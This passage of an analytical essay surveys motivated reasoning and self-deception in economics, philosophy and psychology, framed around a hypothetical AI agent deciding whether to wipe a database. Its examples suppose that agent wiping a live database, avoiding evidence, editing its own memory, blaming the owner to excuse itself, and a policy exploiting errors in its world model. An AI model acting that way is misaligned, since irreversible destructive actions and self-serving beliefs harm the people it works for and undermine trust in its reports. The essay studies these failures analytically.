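A one-step version of the database choice shows how much depends on the correction. Adding 91 to every outcome makes them all positive: 101 for wiping a copy, 1 for wiping a live database and 91 for stopping. The optimistic model puts the probability that the database is live at

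(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 101) ≈ 0.015

With the ordinary reward, the agent values wiping at 99.5 and prefers it to stopping. With the corrected reward, wiping scores ln 41 and stopping scores ln 91, so the agent stops. Since 41 is the true average for wiping, the correction removes all the optimism.

For larger tasks with simulated robots, however, Eysenbach and colleagues left the correction out of the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration and worsened performance. The model was still optimistic. In one task it predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it, and in another it made a running robot more likely to stay upright after tripping. The proof doesn't cover this version, but it roughly matched an established method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. Its value estimates were also more accurate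 on a drawer-opening task, perhaps because the established method's policy was exploiting errors in its model.

Even with the correction, the agent doesn't know the true probability p. It estimates the ratio p/q with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from the model's, and the proof assumes this classifier is ideal. If the records of real transitions leave out the damage, the classifier will accept a model that leaves it out too.

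Optimism is most useful for exploration, because it leads an agent to try things that a cautious estimate would rule out, and some recent methods use it deliberately. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards drift. The agent gives extra weight to the possibility that an option will do well in future, which replaces the usual exploration bonus. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds an imaginary "heaven" state to the agent's model and proves a limit on the resulting overestimate, which depends on how much time the agent expects to spend in that state.

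This kind of exploration works when the agent can recover from disappointing results and learns from them, as when a simulated robot misses the puck and tries again. It doesn't work when a mistake, such as wiping a live database, can't be undone.

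## When people gain from believing something false

Designers sometimes make an artificial agent optimistic so that it will explore. People often seem optimistic even though nobody designed them to be, and some economists explain this by supposing that a belief can have value of its own. A belief can make waiting for a result more pleasant, keep someone working at a hard task, or let them think well of themselves while they do as they please. If the belief is false, these benefits must be weighed against the bad decisions it causes.

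### The pleasure of looking forward

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the observation that people enjoy a good prospect before it arrives. In the simplest version of their model, someone invests money now and spends the proceeds later. The investor's well-being over the two periods is, leaving out a discount for time,

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u]

Here u is the utility of the proceeds, E[u] is its average under the true probabilities, and Ê[u] is its average under the probabilities the investor believes. Ê[u] measures the pleasure of anticipation. The investor chooses whatever looks best under those beliefs. *Optimal expectations* are the beliefs that maximize W, given the choices they lead to.

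Suppose the investor starts with accurate beliefs, and we move a small amount of probability, ε, from a bad result to a good one. The pleasure of looking forward grows in proportion to ε. The investor also mistakenly puts a little more money into the risky asset. This does little harm, because accurate beliefs had led to the best amount, and small changes near the best amount make almost no difference. A mistake twice as large does about four times as much harm, so the harm grows with the square of ε.

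Suppose, for example, that a bias of ε brings a gain of 2ε and a cost of 10ε². A bias of 0.01 then brings a gain of 0.02 and a cost of only 0.001. The best bias is 0.1, where the gain is 0.2 and the cost is 0.1. At a bias of 0.2 the gain and the cost are equal, and any larger bias leaves the investor worse off than accurate beliefs would.

The same reasoning can make people disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a true probability of 0.75 of doing well. At the price where the market settles, 78 per cent of investors believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent believe it is 0.38 and bet against it, so nobody holds the accurate belief. The second group is optimistic about its own bet because it is pessimistic about the asset.

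Experience doesn't necessarily correct such beliefs. In another example, people overestimate their future income and spend too much when young. Each year they earn less than they expected, on average, and they conclude that they were unlucky.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that a rational agent would refuse to corrupt its own model. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the bias is unconscious and hard-wired, so their investor never decides to adopt it. In their model, a bias also benefits the investor only through anticipation, not through better decisions, much as the customer in the earlier example paid the database agent for a sincere belief.

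The model shows which bias would be best for the believer but not how a mind would find it. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people may begin a task with optimistic expectations and check them only when a mistake would have serious consequences. They point out that people tend to report optimistic probabilities when nothing depends on the answer, and that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers are very accurate.

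### Yes-or-no decisions

The argument that a small bias does little harm applies only when the decision can change by a small amount. An investor can put in slightly too much money, but the database agent wipes the database if it puts p, the probability that the database is live, below 0.1, and otherwise stops.

When the evidence supports p = 0.6, an agent that lowers its belief to 0.11 loses nothing, because it still stops. If it lowers the belief to 0.09, it no longer stops and loses 50. The loss doesn't rise gradually, so no smaller loss discourages the bias before it does damage.

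Small biases also lose their advantage. If the evidence supports 0.1 + d, a bias just larger than d makes the agent wipe, and the average loss is 100d. The loss therefore grows in proportion to the bias needed to cross the threshold, rather than to the square of that bias.

Averaged over many decisions, the loss again grows with the square of the bias. Suppose an agent meets databases whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it underestimates each probability by 0.02. This changes its decision in 2 per cent of cases, with an average loss of 1 in each, so the average loss per database is 0.02. Doubling the bias quadruples that loss to 0.08. A small bias can therefore look harmless on average even though the whole loss comes from a few decisions.

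An agent with optimal expectations would hold the belief that gives the highest W. If it stops, it looks forward to 0 and receives 0, so W is 0. If it is going to wipe, its best belief is p = 0, which lets it look forward to 10. When the true probability is 0.6, wiping gives W = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−50) = −20, so the agent does better with a belief that makes it stop. When the true probability is 0.15, wiping gives W = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−5) = +2.5, so the agent does better to believe that the database is certainly a copy. Because the agent benefits from pleasant anticipation, it wipes at true probabilities up to 0.2 instead of 0.1.

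A delay before the damage comes to light makes this worse. If the agent enjoys the prospect for six periods and learns the result in the seventh, total well-being at a true probability of 0.6 is 6 × 10 − 50 = +10. Complete confidence is now the best belief, even though a wipe still causes an average of 50 in damage.

Brunnermeier and Parker also discuss a yes-or-no choice, in which someone can insure an uncertain income by swapping it for its average value. If the income is not very risky, the best beliefs are optimistic and the person turns the insurance down. If it is very risky, the best beliefs are pessimistic enough to make the person accept. In this model, high stakes keep people from adopting beliefs that lead to bad choices, but only if they would bear the losses themselves. If someone else would lose the database, that loss affects their beliefs only as far as they care about it.

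### Forgetting bad news

In Bénabou and Tirole's models from 2002 and 2004, a false belief can be valuable for a different reason. As Brunnermeier and Parker describe these models, a person is a series of selves with conflicting preferences and imperfect memories, and each self can influence the next through what it passes on.

Suppose a task takes effort worth 6 units tomorrow and, if it succeeds, later brings a reward worth 10. Today's self thinks the task is worth doing if the chance of success is above 0.6. Tomorrow's self will be more impatient and value the later reward at only three-quarters as much, so it will do the task only if the chance is above 0.8. The person had estimated the chance at 0.85, but bad news now lowers the estimate to 0.7. Today's self still wants the task done, but tomorrow's self would not do it, so today's self gains by forgetting the news.

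But tomorrow's self may know that it tends to forget bad news, and then remembering none is only weak evidence that there was none. If bad news arrives half the time and the person always forgets it, tomorrow's self puts the chance of success at the average of 0.85 and 0.7, or 0.775, and gives up anyway. Forgetting works only if bad news arrives less than a third of the time. Even then, the person is too confident after bad news and slightly too doubtful when there was none.

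People can also learn about themselves by remembering what they did. They may remember giving to charity as proof of kindness, or breaking a resolution as proof of weakness. People who care about their self-image therefore have a motive to avoid situations where they would learn something unwelcome about themselves.

Zimmermann tested the role of memory in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). Participants took an intelligence test, received imperfect feedback on how they ranked within a group, and stated their beliefs about their rank either soon afterwards or a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, while bad feedback lowered them at first but had less effect after a month. Participants were also worse at recalling bad feedback. Paying them to be accurate reduced the asymmetry, which is hard to explain if bad feedback is just less memorable.

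The participants evidently understood the bad news when they received it, since it changed their beliefs. An experiment that measured beliefs only on the first day could have missed the bias.

### Choosing not to know

It is easier to avoid bad news than to forget it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a version of the dictator game, in which one participant chooses payments for both players and the other has no say. The dictator receives $6 from option A and $5 from option B. The recipient's payment depends on which of two games they are playing:

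| Dictator's choice | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient |
| B | $5 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient |

In one treatment, dictators knew that giving up a dollar would bring the recipient four. In another, they saw only their own payments but could click a button to see the recipient's at no charge, yet 44 per cent chose without looking. Dictators in this second treatment were significantly less generous than when they had the information from the start.

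An ordinary expected-value calculation can't explain why a fair-minded dictator would refuse to look, because she never gains by staying ignorant. Suppose she dislikes leaving the recipient with $1 as much as losing k dollars, and the two games are equally likely. If k is above 1 and she looks, she picks B when their interests conflict and A when they agree, for an average of 5.5. If she doesn't look and picks A, she averages 6 − k/2, which is less. If k is below 1, she picks A in both games, so looking makes no difference.

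She can gain from ignorance if her discomfort depends on what she knows. Suppose knowingly hurting the recipient feels as bad as losing $3, while taking an action that might hurt them feels as bad as losing 40 cents. Ignorance is then worth $5.60 to her, and she prefers it. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many of the dictators who chose fairly when informed did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

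Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, collected ignorance rates from 14 published studies. The rates ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, with a median of 44 per cent. Some participants stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

But the ignorance rate overstates how many people are protecting a belief. A dictator who would take the $6 anyway has no reason to click, and Grossman and Hua note that inattention may account for a sizable share of the rest. The fall in generosity is a better measure. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, 40 per cent avoided the information, while altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points.

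The effect also depends on details that should not matter much to someone determined to stay ignorant. Ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when the payments appeared unless they chose to hide them. In one study, it also fell substantially when participants decided about the information and the money on separate screens, although an earlier comparison had found almost no difference. But Grossman and Hua report some evidence of a motive: when ignorance is the default, people readily choose to find out if not knowing no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish.

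A dictator who doesn't look may still have an accurate belief. If she thinks her interests and the recipient's are equally likely to conflict or agree, her evidence supports that. But what she wants has affected which evidence she has, as it would for a database agent that chose not to read the customer orders. A free test was worth 4 to that agent, so refusing to read them would be a sign that the agent valued something besides the outcome.

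### Thinking badly of the person who will lose

People who can't avoid the question may answer it in their own favour. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently upset*, tested this with a "corruption game", a dictator game in which the recipient can also behave badly by accepting a side payment in exchange for shrinking the total amount available to the two players. The dictator decides how many of the recipient's tokens to take and has to guess whether the recipient accepted the side payment.

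The experimenters let some dictators take more of the tokens than others, without drawing attention to the difference. Those who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that the recipient had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly. The 2010 version of *Conveniently Upset* reports that these dictators also guessed that a higher proportion of all recipients acted unfairly.

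This is close to the test for motivated belief, which holds the evidence fixed and varies only the incentive. A dictator's limit is not evidence about the recipient's character. It could be evidence about the recipient's behaviour only if recipients knew the limit and reacted to it, and dictators took that into account.

The dictators' belief was useful because it made taking the tokens seem fair, even though it was unpleasant. Simple wishful thinking would lead dictators to expect honesty, since a recipient who takes a side payment leaves less money to share. A database agent might similarly decide that the owner had been careless and deserved to lose the data, which would make wiping it seem less wrong without changing p.

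It is less clear whether dictators took more because they had become suspicious, or took the tokens because they could and found a reason afterwards. The prize makes it less likely that they were reporting an excuse they didn't believe, but someone who cares enough about having an excuse may be willing to lose the prize.

### Is the optimism real?

The claim that people are optimistic in general has weaker support. Sharot, Korn and Dolan provided some of the best-known evidence for it in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease and robbery, told them how common each one was among people like them, and then asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than they had guessed, so they seemed to learn more from good news than from bad.

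Shah and colleagues replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that unbiased people can produce the same pattern. The experiment counts the average risk as bad news if it is higher than someone's estimate of their own risk, but people often have reasons to think they are safer or less safe than average.

Suppose a woman believes that 30 per cent of people get a certain disease and that her own risk is 20 per cent, because she has never smoked. She then learns that the average is 25 per cent, which is good news because the disease is rarer than she thought. If she keeps the same ratio between her own odds and the average odds, Bayes' rule lowers her own risk to about 16 per cent. But the experiment counts this as bad news because 25 is higher than her own estimate of 20, so her sensible correction looks like a refusal to accept bad news.

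In five experiments, Shah and colleagues compared people's updates with what Bayes' rule required and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They argued that nobody, themselves included, had a perfect test for it. Garrett and Sharot (2017) responded with further analyses in which they still found optimistic updating, so the dispute is unresolved.

A similar problem affects the well-known finding that most people consider themselves better than average. Benoît and Dubra (2011) prove in *Apparent overconfidence* that this can happen in a population of perfect Bayesians.

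Suppose half of all drivers are safe and never crash, while the other half each have a 40 per cent chance of crashing in their first year. Nobody knows at first which kind they are. After a year, 80 per cent of drivers have not crashed. Each of these drivers should put the probability of being a safe driver at 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. So 80 per cent of drivers correctly believe they are probably in the better half.

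Such data can still reveal overconfidence if the numbers are extreme enough. Suppose 70 per cent of people say they are more likely than not to be in the top 30 per cent. If they were all Bayesians with a correct picture of the population, more than 35 per cent of people would have to be in the top 30 per cent, which is impossible. Asking people for their probability of being in the top half gives a stricter test, because the average answer has to be exactly one half. In the driving example, the average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5.

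These criticisms apply to studies that infer a motive from a pattern of beliefs. They matter much less for Di Tella and colleagues' experiment, which compared two groups with different incentives to believe the same thing. If people were unbiased, both groups would give the same answers, even if those answers looked odd.

### Belief as an unconscious bet

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a model of motivated reasoning that includes both Bayesian inference and incentives. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one would gain if God exists. Rigoli suggests that people make such bets all the time without knowing it.

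His model has two stages, both unconscious. First, the mind uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is. Then it calculates the expected value of accepting each one, and the person consciously believes whichever has the highest. In his example, someone gives a probability of 0.2 to climate change being real. Accepting that it is real is worth 10 if true and 2 if false, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting that it is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person believes in climate change despite having found it improbable. The person's confidence is the difference between the two expected values, 1.6.

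For the database agent, let V(a, h) be the value of accepting hypothesis a when h is true. The agent will believe that the database is a copy if

(1 − p) × [V(copy, copy) − V(live, copy)] > p × [V(live, live) − V(copy, live)]

Suppose only the agent's next action matters, so that accepting "copy" means wiping and accepting "live" means stopping. The inequality then gives the usual threshold, and the agent believes "copy" only when p is below 0.1. An agent that puts p at 0.3 will be convinced that the database is live, although it is probably a copy. This inaccurate belief leads the agent to stop, which is the right action.

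The harm comes from rewards for the belief itself. In Rigoli's example, Sally hears a respected climatologist, but her friends ridicule people who worry about the climate, so she ends up convinced that the climatologist is wrong. If the database agent receives a reward R for believing "copy", whether or not it is true, the threshold rises from 0.1 to (10 + R)/100. If the evidence supports p = 0.6 and R is above 50, the agent will believe "copy" and wipe the database.

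Hoping that the database is a copy does not by itself change what the agent believes. If the agent would benefit from the database being a copy whatever it believed, that benefit is added to both V(copy, copy) and V(live, copy) and cancels out. Rigoli therefore says that his model predicts no general optimism, which fits reviews that have found mixed evidence for such optimism. But this prediction depends on what V includes. The pleasure of looking forward that Brunnermeier and Parker describe comes from holding the belief, so it would count towards R and produce optimism.

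### Telling the bet from plain Bayesian updating

Rigoli's main evidence is that people judge dangers more likely when underestimating them would do more harm. In one experiment he describes, participants read about a child picking apples in an orchard where some were poisonous, and estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could still put up a fence than when he could do nothing.

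Participants may not have believed the higher figure they gave. The father was going to decide about the fence after hearing their estimate, so those who wanted him to build it had a reason to exaggerate. A convincing test would have to separate what people believe from what they want someone else to do.

Rigoli also predicts when an argument will make people more certain of the opposite view, which is known as the backfire effect. He expects it only when people dislike the speaker, and expects it to grow with the dislike, regardless of the speaker's reliability. He argues that models without motivation can't produce the effect. But a Bayesian will become less confident in a claim after hearing it if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. If listeners think a politician would give a certain warning 50 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent of the time when it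 is false, hearing the warning should make them doubt it more. People may well think this about politicians they dislike, so an experiment testing Rigoli's prediction would have to measure or control trust separately from dislike. Researchers also disagree about how often the backfire effect happens, if it happens at all.

Judgments about source reliability may also explain some of the evidence for confirmation bias. Someone who hears a surprising claim can reasonably conclude that its source is less trustworthy and give the claim less weight. Rigoli accepts this explanation but thinks it is incomplete, and he does not claim that existing evidence settles the matter.

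To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would need to give everyone the same evidence from the same source and randomly assign how large a reward they get for holding a belief. The reward must carry no information about whether the belief is true, and participants should also be paid for accuracy. The reward will not affect their beliefs if they are only doing Bayesian updating. If Rigoli is right, their beliefs will shift as the reward grows and shift back as the payment for accuracy grows.

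The experimenter also has to set the rewards in advance. Researchers who estimate them afterwards can explain almost any belief by supposing that the person found it valuable, and Rigoli admits that his model is flexible enough to invite this criticism. Di Tella and colleagues' experiment meets most of these conditions, but it doesn't show whether the suspicious dictators also had an accurate estimate, as Rigoli's model implies. Researchers could check this by removing the reward without giving new evidence. In his model, the belief should then return to what the evidence supports, whereas a person whose estimate had really changed would have no reason to change it back.

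## How human thinking lets desires steer belief

In Rigoli's model, people can believe one thing while unconsciously holding an accurate estimate that contradicts it. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception requires such a split. Psychologists have studied how a wish changes a belief. There is a separate dispute about why people deceive themselves, since doing so often harms them.

### Can one mind both know and not know?

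Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, sets out two puzzles for the traditional account, which models self-deception on lying to someone else. On this account, self-deceivers would have to believe a claim and its opposite at the same time, and fall for a trick while knowing how it works.

The philosopher Donald Davidson answered by picturing the mind as several partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, as Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). A person can then accept each of two contradictory claims separately without accepting the contradiction. A belief can also cause another belief without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Nazi official who recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil. That recognition makes him want to believe he is innocent, and so helps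 cause the belief, although it is no evidence for it.

Davidson thought that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, because otherwise they would have no motive to twist it. The philosopher John Heil objects that Davidson's idea of a divided mind becomes implausible once spelled out, and that other models explain irrationality without it. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends the idea against both objections.

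Mele offers a model without the division. In one of his examples, Sam has long trusted his wife, Sally. She now comes home late about twice a week, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that if she were having an affair she would hide it, so her meeting Jones in public suggests that she is innocent. He is wrong. Sam can find the evidence unpleasant merely because he suspects an affair, without believing in it even unconsciously.

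A person can also form a motivated belief without intending to. Mele imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and avoids thinking about the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than he loved anyone else. She looks at the photographs because they comfort her, and the belief is a side effect.

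Even deceiving somebody else does not require knowing the truth. In an example from van Fraassen (1985), someone who doesn't know that a bridge is dangerous persuades you that it is safe, because he would benefit if you believed it.

People can deceive themselves on purpose if they leave enough time to forget doing it. Mele's forgetful prankster, Ike, writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing this is false, and believes it when he reads the entry weeks later. This is belief tampering, much like an agent editing its own memory. Mele accepts that such self-deception is possible but thinks it has little in common with what Sam does.

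Critics object that if a wish alone could bias people, they would deceive themselves about nearly everything they want. In Mele's example, Don wanted his article to be ready while he was revising it. After a journal rejected it, he wanted the referees to be wrong. He deceived himself only about the referees, although his wish and the evidence may have been equally strong in both cases. Some philosophers conclude that he must have unconsciously decided to deceive himself the second time. Mele replies that something must have made him decide then and not earlier, and that cause could have produced the bias directly. For example, Don may have cared much more about not submitting a bad paper than about being fair to the referees.

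### Experiments on contradictory beliefs

Psychologists have looked for evidence that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Sackeim and Gur played people recordings of voices, and some who failed to identify their own voice still showed the skin response that usually accompanies recognition. Mele doubts that a skin response amounts to a belief. Another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the participants may only have sensed that the voice was familiar.

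In an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), participants held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told some of them that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, told others that lower tolerance was, and repeated the test. Participants tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, although doing so on purpose could not improve their hearts. Most denied having tried to change it. Wanting a good result, and believing that a longer or shorter time would be one, is enough to explain the shift. Quattrone and Tversky went further and concluded that many participants unconsciously knew what they were doing, but as Mele points out, people can act on a motive without realising it.

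Some people who seem to deceive themselves may not hold the false belief. An entry on self-deception at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, describes a woman who says she talked herself into believing in God. She often speaks about how her belief helps her but never about God helping her. The entry suggests that she doesn't believe in God but believes that she does. This is one interpretation of a conversation, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on what people report about their own beliefs.

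### Building a reasonable case

Kunda argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different ones.

In a 1987 study that Mele describes, Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article claiming that caffeine caused a breast disease in women. Women who were heavy consumers of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who were light consumers. Among the men, whom the disease did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. Heavy consumers might have known more about caffeine, since Kunda could not assign caffeine habits at random. But in another study that described the hazard as fairly minor, the women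 who consumed a lot were no more sceptical than the other women, which makes it more likely that those in the first study doubted the claim because they wanted it to be false.

Other experiments show limits on what people can convince themselves of. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led extraverts and introverts to think that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In related experiments, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled memories of being introverted faster. Kunda acknowledges that most of the evidence for a biased memory search is indirect.

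A simple example shows how much a selective search of memory could shift a belief. Suppose a student starts with even odds that she is an extravert. She has six memories of being outgoing, each of which doubles the odds, and six of being shy, each of which halves them. All twelve together leave the odds even. If she recalls only four outgoing memories and two shy ones, the odds rise to 2⁴/2², or 4 to 1, so her probability of being an extravert goes from 0.5 to 0.8. She weighs each memory correctly, but she treats the six she recalled as a fair sample of the twelve.

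Kunda suggests that a wish may influence belief only by affecting which question people ask themselves. People who ask themselves whether they are extraverted recall more extraverted behaviour than people who ask whether they are introverted, because people tend to look for examples that fit the idea they are testing. A stronger motive might also lead people to ask more questions. Someone who dislikes a study might ask first whether its method was faulty, then whether the researcher was incompetent, and then whether the results were weak.

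If the bias comes from how people search for reasons, making them search for opposing reasons should help more than telling them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that instructions to be objective and unbiased did not stop people from judging research more harshly when it contradicted their views. The bias disappeared when participants were asked how they would have judged the same study if its results had been the opposite.

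### How wants choose the data

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes explains why people seldom look unprompted for evidence against what they want to believe. Someone who hopes their wallet is full will learn that it is empty by looking inside. But reward trains people's decisions about where to look, what to read and whom to talk to, and those decisions determine what data the brain's predictive model learns from.

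Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't will himself to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His predictive model will then learn the belief from the stories in the ordinary way.

Byrnes uses the word *valence* for the brain's running assessment of whether a thought is good or bad. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. A thought's valence is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

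Suppose a person wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. He keeps the ending, "and then the coconut is open", in mind while he looks for a plan that could lead to it. If that ending has a valence of +3 and thinking through a tedious step has a valence of −1, the whole thought comes to +2, so he keeps looking. Now suppose he has designed a widget and tries to work out how it might fail. The ending is now "and then the widget fails", which would embarrass him and mean more work. If that ending has a valence of −3, the same tedious step brings the total to −4, and he will drop the search at the first excuse. He can therefore find many ways for the widget to work and few ways for it to fail, even if he judges each one correctly.

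The avoidance can start even earlier. People learn from experience that thinking hard about a good argument against their view may make them doubt that view. If they dislike that prospect, for instance because their friends would think less of them, the argument becomes unattractive before they have read it, even if they sincerely wish they wanted to read it.

A person's desires are not always obvious. Byrnes gives the example of small children who make a show of being unable to do something easy, because they want to prove that an adult's request was unreasonable. Similarly, the suspicious dictators in Di Tella and colleagues' experiment had a use for an unpleasant belief.

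Anxious rumination does not fit this pattern. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, although none of these thoughts is welcome. Byrnes treats this as a true exception and explains it by *involuntary attention*, the kind an itch causes. The parent's brain drops each unpleasant thought, but anxiety keeps attention on the missing child, so another unpleasant thought takes its place.

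People can also learn to look for bad news. Byrnes recommends making it less painful to be wrong and taking pride in being someone who checks. Organisations can give the job to a "red team", whose members want the plan to fail. People also pick up the habit from experience if their errors affect them quickly and personally. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A false political belief rarely harms the believer directly.

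Byrnes describes a second way desires influence beliefs. The brain treats valence as information and uses it to sort things into categories, so someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. This could explain a finding by Finucane and colleagues (2000), whose participants tended to rate a technology either as safe and useful or as risky and useless. Reading that its benefits were high lowered their estimates of its risks. But Byrnes thinks some participants may have taken a question about benefits as asking whether the technology was good overall. Using valence as evidence can also be reasonable, because good qualities often go together, and a company that makes excellent mufflers, for example, probably makes decent tires.

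### Does self-deception help people persuade others?

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection favoured self-deception because it helps people deceive others, an idea he later developed with the psychologist William von Hippel. Believing a falsehood helps a person tell it convincingly, because people who know they are lying may give themselves away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice.

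Trivers assumed that self-deceivers still hold the true belief unconsciously. Mele replies that the unconscious belief would not help them and might even cause the signs of nervousness they need to avoid, since the unconscious recognition that Sackeim and Gur claimed to find showed up in people's skin responses. Trivers's theory therefore works better if self-deceivers, like Sam, never come to believe the truth.

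Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). They gave participants a difficult test, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This group became more overconfident, even in their private estimates. When the experimenters used imperfect feedback to raise some participants' confidence, those participants also became more persuasive.

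The chance to persuade others can inflate people's beliefs, and the inflated beliefs can earn them money. But the money also gave participants a reason to dwell on the questions they had answered well, and Byrnes's mechanism would then produce the same overconfidence. The result therefore does not show that people deceive themselves because evolution selected the habit for persuasion.

In studies that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and often showed less bias. In a simulated murder trial, for example, the evidence such participants heard first had less influence on their verdicts. An audience alone therefore doesn't make people self-serving. But participants in the trial had no reason to prefer either verdict, so the result doesn't count against Trivers's theory, which is about people with something to gain.

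In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth argues that the need to persuade others explains only some everyday cases of motivated reasoning. Someone who promised to pick up a partner at six but stayed for hours in an interesting conversation will do better in the argument that follows if they believe they were justified. Persuasion is a weaker explanation when Wentworth is playing a computer game alone at 10 pm and tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. It also doesn't explain why people who are plainly at fault make excuses when an apology would serve them better.

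A defender of Trivers could say that a habit that evolved for arguments with others also operates when people are alone. That might explain the game. The excuses are harder to explain, because the audience is present and the story backfires. They could still come from a habit that helps on average, but then the theory no longer predicts which cases to expect. Wentworth has much the same objection to explaining the game by an imaginary audience.

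### Two planners in one head

Wentworth proposes that the brain has two systems for evaluating plans. An older, short-range planner looks for whatever will feel good soon. A newer, long-range planner considers tomorrow, reputation and what other people think. At 10 pm the long-range planner favours going to bed, which would end the fun, so the short-range planner tries other outputs, including thoughts such as the one about the natural stopping point. It settles on those that the long-range planner accepts. This resembles model exploitation, because one part of the brain finds the errors in another.

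Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning didn't help people even in the distant past. In this view, it survives because long-range planning developed recently in humans, and evolution hasn't had time to make the two planners work together. If so, other mammals should show little motivated reasoning. Byrnes asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse engages in it.

One commenter points to gamblers who think their next lottery ticket is a good bet. This false belief brings no obvious short-term reward unless holding it is pleasant, as in the economists' models. Wentworth's account can cover the gamblers if it adds that assumption, but then the short-range planner is pursuing the belief for its own sake.

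His main example may not involve a false belief. A player who says that half an hour won't matter may know how tired he will be, in which case he is rationalising. One could check by asking him, before his next turn, to bet on when he will go to bed.

### Reward learning in the wrong place

Scott Alexander offers a related explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if reward trained your vision, you would learn not to see lions, and one would eat you. Vision must therefore learn in some other way. But turning your head to check a yellowish blob you glimpsed is an action, and reward does train actions.

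Most people would look at the blob, but many who suspect they are behind on their taxes can't bring themselves to open the budgeting program. Alexander speculates that the brain uses a mixture of areas for new kinds of task, such as taxes and politics, and that some of these areas learn from reward. If 5 per cent of a person's thinking about taxes happened in those areas, it might teach them not to check without being able to convince them that the taxes were done.

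Novelty explains the tax example better than Alexander's other one, the husband who believes that his wife is faithful, because infidelity is not a new problem for humans.

Alexander and Byrnes agree about the head-turning, but Alexander also allows that reward may affect how far people change their minds after seeing an unwelcome fact. The experiment by Lord and colleagues favours Byrnes on this point. Asking participants to imagine the opposite results removed the bias, even though they still wanted the same conclusion. This would be expected if they had merely failed to look for reasons on the other side, but not if reward had directly weakened their response to unwelcome results. However, this was one experiment on one kind of judgment, and participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted.

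### A failure that needs no purpose

Replying to Wentworth, Byrnes argues that evolution's failure to remove motivated reasoning needs no more explanation than its failure to make humans fly, because either change would take a very different design. A mind that plans by searching for thoughts that seem good will discover that it can avoid unpleasant possibilities by not thinking about them. Byrnes expects capable AI systems to have the same weakness to some extent. He doubts that an equally effective design without it exists, but this is a conjecture.

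Byrnes's account is compatible with the others. He thinks the persuasion theory is probably true "on the margin", and another commenter points out that a short-range planner could put pressure on a long-range one even if evolution could never have fixed the problem. But Byrnes denies that motivated reasoning needs a special purpose, and the examples of the lone game player and the unhelpful excuses support him.

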